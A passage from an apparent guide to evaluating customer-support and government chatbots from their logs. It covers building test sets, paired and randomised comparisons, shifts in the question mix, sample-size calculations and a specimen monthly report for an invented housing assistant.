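A test set is a fixed list of questions, each with a correct answer, that a team runs on every new version of its chatbot before release. The log is a better source of questions than the chatbot's documents, because people who write questions from a document tend to ask only what can be answered from it. For the chatbot at Argonne National Laboratory, Jiang and colleagues reduced 2,320 user messages to 1,512 distinct questions. An AI agent drafted reference answers, and a person accepted, edited or rejected each one. The researchers then froze the sets they planned to use so nobody could drop an awkward question later.

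Repeated questions help rank faults by showing how many people each one affects, but they would skew a test set. One opening question appeared 33 times in Argonne's log, and including every copy in the test set would count a single fault 33 times.

The people making the repairs should see only some of the test questions. If they can see every question, they will adjust the instructions and documents until those questions work, and the score will rise faster than the quality of the chatbot. The housing office might let developers study two-thirds of its questions and have someone else run the rest, reporting only the total score. All the questions from one conversation should go in the same group, because they often fail for the same reason. If the office tries ten versions on the withheld questions and keeps the one with the best score, some of that version's lead will be luck, so the office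 needs fresh questions from time to time.

#### Why past failures can't measure accuracy

A set made only of past failures shows whether known faults remain, but it can't estimate accuracy. The old version scores 0% on it by construction, and the set contains no answers that a repair could spoil. Suppose a new version of the housing assistant corrects 30% of the old wrong answers but spoils 5% of the correct ones:

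new accuracy = 78% + (22% × 30%) − (78% × 5%) = 80.7%

A test on past failures alone would show only the 30% that the new version fixed. If the new version also got 10% of the previously correct answers wrong, overall accuracy would fall to 76.8%, but the score on past failures would be the same. The office should therefore keep a random sample of questions as well as the failures and report the two scores separately. GDS required each change to GOV.UK Chat to improve at least one of its six criteria without making any of the others worse.

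Some past failures will also disappear on a second attempt without any repair, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Jiang and colleagues measured this when they tried to stop Argonne's chatbot from asking needless clarifying questions. With Claude Opus 4.8 writing the replies, the chatbot asked for clarification on 145 of 288 test questions. It did so on 128 when they reran it unchanged, and on 101 when they gave it new instructions. The new instructions therefore account for about 27 of the total drop of 44.

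The change also made the chatbot fail more often to ask for information it needed, 9 times compared with 4 in the second run. Jiang and colleagues had tested the change only offline, and they left experts to decide whether to adopt it.

#### Comparing two versions on the same questions

Asking both versions the same questions removes any difference between users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, did this at Airbnb before releasing a redesigned customer-support assistant. They replayed logged messages through the new system while customers saw only the old one's replies. The old system referred to an action that didn't exist, such as a refund option, in 2.14% of cases, and the new one never did. They also set the conditions for release in advance, including at least 90% of answers correct and no more than 1% bad responses.

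Even when two versions are tested on the same questions, a small difference between them can be due to chance. *Optimizing Retrieval Components for a Shared Backbone via Component-Wise Multi-Stage Training* (2026) compares two versions of the search system used by several legal chatbots on 389 real queries. Judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the new one 173 times and the old one 144 times, with 72 ties. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten, so it is reasonable that the paper calls the comparison a sanity check.

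A replay can't show how users would have reacted to the new reply, and offline scores can lead a team to pick the wrong version. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* describes how developers at T-Tech compared two candidates for a support chatbot. The offline comparisons judged how closely each candidate's replies followed human operators' templates, and one candidate won 74% of those that had a winner. With real customers, that candidate closed 79% of conversations without a human, while the other closed 84%.

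### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The easiest live test is to compare the month before a change with the month after, but other things also change between months. Cold weather brings questions about heating, and a leaflet posted to every tenant brings new users. A redesigned screen may alter what people type or whether they click the rating buttons.

A chatbot's measured performance can fall just because its users change. Rosa, an intent-based chatbot in Norway, answers questions about hereditary breast and ovarian cancer. Siglen, Vetti and colleagues (2025) report in *Patients' and healthcare professionals' experiences with implementing the Rosa chatbot* that 88.7% of its replies were accurate when healthy people at risk tested it, but only 80.1% when newly diagnosed patients used it. The patients asked about prognosis, treatment and surgery, which Rosa had not been designed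 to cover. The share of replies saying "I don't understand" rose from 9.7% to 13.3%.

Canada's AI Answers, a retrieval-augmented chatbot for government websites, shows how many things can change at once. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) published the following results in a blog post that it updated after each trial:

| | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
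| Questions | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Web pages inviting people to try it | 2 | 12 | 112 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Positive feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

The team made several changes because of what it saw in the logs, including translating questions in other languages before searching and adding a scroll indicator because some users hadn't noticed the chatbot's clarifying questions. These changes may have caused the rise in measured accuracy that followed, but the trials also differed in other ways. The first trial recruited people from a sign-in page, while the third recruited them from pages on subjects such as employment insurance, public service pensions and flu. The government announced the federal budget during the second trial. In the third, software rather than experts graded 174 of the 1,155 answers evaluated.

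The size of the first graded sample is unclear. The post gives it as 800 questions in one place and as 13% of the total, or about 230, in another. Chance could explain the rise from 94% to 96.7% if the sample was 230 questions, but would not easily explain it if the sample was 800 and the samples were random.

Positive feedback fell much more, by 23 points. The team's explanation is that the third trial covered more complex subjects. The drop could also have happened because a different group of people chose to give ratings, and the post doesn't include the number of raters. Someone who saw only the feedback would have concluded that the chatbot was getting worse, but the expert grades suggested that it was improving.

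GOV.UK Chat's rise in accuracy also has more than one possible cause, since GDS credits both its data scientists and newer language models.

### When the mix of questions changes

Accuracy can rise on every kind of question and still fall overall. Suppose that the invented housing assistant's questions are either easy or hard, and that a repair improves both:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy questions | 90% | 92% |
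| Accuracy on hard questions | 60% | 62% |
| Easy questions as a share of the total | 60% | 40% |
| **Overall accuracy** | **78%** | **74%** |

The overall figures come from weighting each group by its share:

before = 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 60% = 78%

after = 0.40 × 92% + 0.60 × 62% = 74%

The repair worked, but tenants began asking more hard questions, perhaps because they had come to trust the assistant. To separate the two effects, the analyst applies the old mix to the new results:

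after, with the old mix = 0.60 × 92% + 0.40 × 62% = 80%

The assistant therefore improved by two points, while the change in the mix lowered the overall result by six. Using the new mix for both periods gives 72% before and 74% after, also a two-point rise. The two methods agree exactly only because results for easy and hard questions improved by the same amount. If easy questions had gained four points and hard ones none, the rise would have been 2.4 points with the old mix and 1.6 with the new one, so a report should include which mix was used.

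The 74% is still worth reporting because it describes the answers tenants received. The correction accounts only for differences that the categories capture. If the questions labelled "hard" became harder, some of the distortion would remain.

An organisation's own decisions can change the mix of questions its chatbot receives. In June 2025, 12% of the questions to AI Answers were one or two words long. According to the Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025), the team responded in July by blocking very short questions, advising people on how to ask and offering them a search instead. That may well have helped users, but it also removed questions that would have been difficult for the chatbot to answer. If a chatbot were right on 60% of these short questions and 90% of the others, blocking the short ones would raise its accuracy from 86.4% to 90% without improving any of its answers.

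A team can also raise satisfaction by sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to human staff, which leaves the chatbot with the easy cases. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, which describes support chatbots at the digital bank Nubank.

### Assigning users to versions at random

Random assignment deals with all these problems. The software randomly assigns each user to one of two groups and shows each group a different version of the chatbot over the same period. Both groups then experience the same weather, publicity and rule changes, and any differences in who they are and what they ask are due to chance. Assigning users rather than individual questions prevents anyone from seeing both versions in one conversation.

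The assignment to groups is worth checking. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) compared the groups' records from before the experiment and found no material differences. *AGR* (2026) first ran a seven-day A/A test on its search system, with both groups getting the same version, and then ran the real comparison for another seven days. A large difference in the A/A test would indicate a fault in the assignment or the measurement.

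#### A support chatbot rebuilt from its logs

T-Tech's trial is one of the clearest published examples of a repair based on logs. The company's intent-based chatbot answered questions about its referral programme. The developers checked 8,680 factual statements in human operators' past replies against the chatbot's documents and customer records, and used the gaps they found to improve both. They also trained a language model on the logged conversations. For eight days, they randomly assigned customers to the old chatbot or the new one, with about 17,500 conversations in each group.

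| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed interactions with an error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Conversations closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customers in contact again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Response rate for satisfaction scores | 10.1% | 8.8% |

Assessors who didn't know which chatbot they were reviewing found far fewer errors in the new one's conversations. Customer satisfaction fell slightly, though that could be chance, so a team that relied on customers' scores would have seen no benefit. Because the trial compared two whole systems, it's unclear how much of the gain came from better documents and how much from the new model. After the launch, reviewers found errors in 12% of consultations, but the mix of customers may have differed from the trial's.

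#### How many answers a test needs

The sample size for each version depends on how small a change the office wants to detect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares expected with the old and new versions. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it will detect a real change from p₁ to p₂ four times out of five.

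To detect a rise in accuracy from 78% to 82%, the office needs about 1,560 graded answers per version. Grading both sets at five minutes per answer would take 260 hours. Detecting a rise to 86% would take only about 360 answers per version, since halving the change roughly quadruples the sample needed. These sample sizes assume that the answers are independent, so the office should grade no more than one per tenant.

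Comparing versions by their ratings takes an even larger test. Detecting a rise in the share of positive ratings from 44.4% to 48.4% takes about 2,430 ratings per version. Tenants rate only 3.6% of answers, so each version would have to give about 68,000 answers. The two versions together would give 8,500 answers a month, so the test would take 16 months.

The new version may also change who chooses to rate, so the office should compare the two groups' response rates. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, reports that response rates stayed similar between groups throughout. Similar rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people may still be rating in each group. A version may also get higher ratings only because it is more pleasing, so the office should choose between versions based on graded accuracy.

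Small tests often end without a clear result. When Zhao and colleagues tried Airbnb's new assistant on a small share of users, the proportion who solved their own problem rose by 5.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12, so the assistant might have helped a great deal or not at all. A team that checks such a test every day and stops when the result looks good will often mistake chance for improvement. The team should choose the sample size and end date before the test starts.

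A small organisation can grade fewer answers by comparing both versions on the same questions. If the new version corrects 7% of answers and spoils 3%, accuracy rises by four points, and about 490 questions are enough to detect the rise. Each question needs two grades, one for each version, so the total is 980 grades instead of 3,120. The office could use this method for most repairs and keep live tests for changes that might alter how tenants behave.

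### A specimen monthly report

The Canadian government's guidance, *Iterative design for AI help applications*, measures success by how many people say the chatbot solved their problem and by the rated accuracy of its answers, rather than by the number of users. A manager also needs to know how much evidence supports each figure. The next page is a report on the invented housing assistant.

**Housing assistant: report for 1–31 March**

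The assistant received 10,000 typed questions in 5,000 conversations. This total excludes staff tests, automated traffic, accidental repeats and 1,500 button clicks.

| Measure | Result | Based on | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rate, all questions | 85% | 8,500 of 10,000 questions | None needed (full count) |
| Answer rate, in-scope questions | 90% | Estimated 8,075 of 8,975, from random samples of 400 answers and 150 declined questions | 89% to 91% |
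| Accuracy | 78% | 312 of 400 answers chosen at random and graded by housing officers | 74% to 82% |
| Satisfaction | 80% | Random survey of 400 tenants: 160 replied (40%), and officers telephoned 60 of the other 240 and reached 48 | About 73% to 87%, not allowing for those never reached |
| Positive ratings | 44% | 136 of 306 ratings; response rate 3.6% of 8,500 answers | 39% to 50% for chance alone; not valid for all tenants |
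| No transfer to an officer, and no call on the same subject within a week | 76% | 3,800 of 5,000 conversations, matched with telephone records to 7 April | None needed (full count) |

Accuracy was two points higher in March than in February, when it was 76% (304 of 400 answers). The difference could be chance (95% confidence interval −4 to +8 points). Applying February's mix of subjects to March's results doesn't change the difference. The software, rating buttons and grading criteria were the same in both months.

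**Transfers are the first subject to fix.** The assistant gave about 240 wrong answers on transfers (plausible range 140 to 350, based on 28 graded answers). Some tenants may have missed an appeal deadline. The transfers team will correct the page by 12 April, and an officer who did not work on the correction will run the withheld test questions before release.
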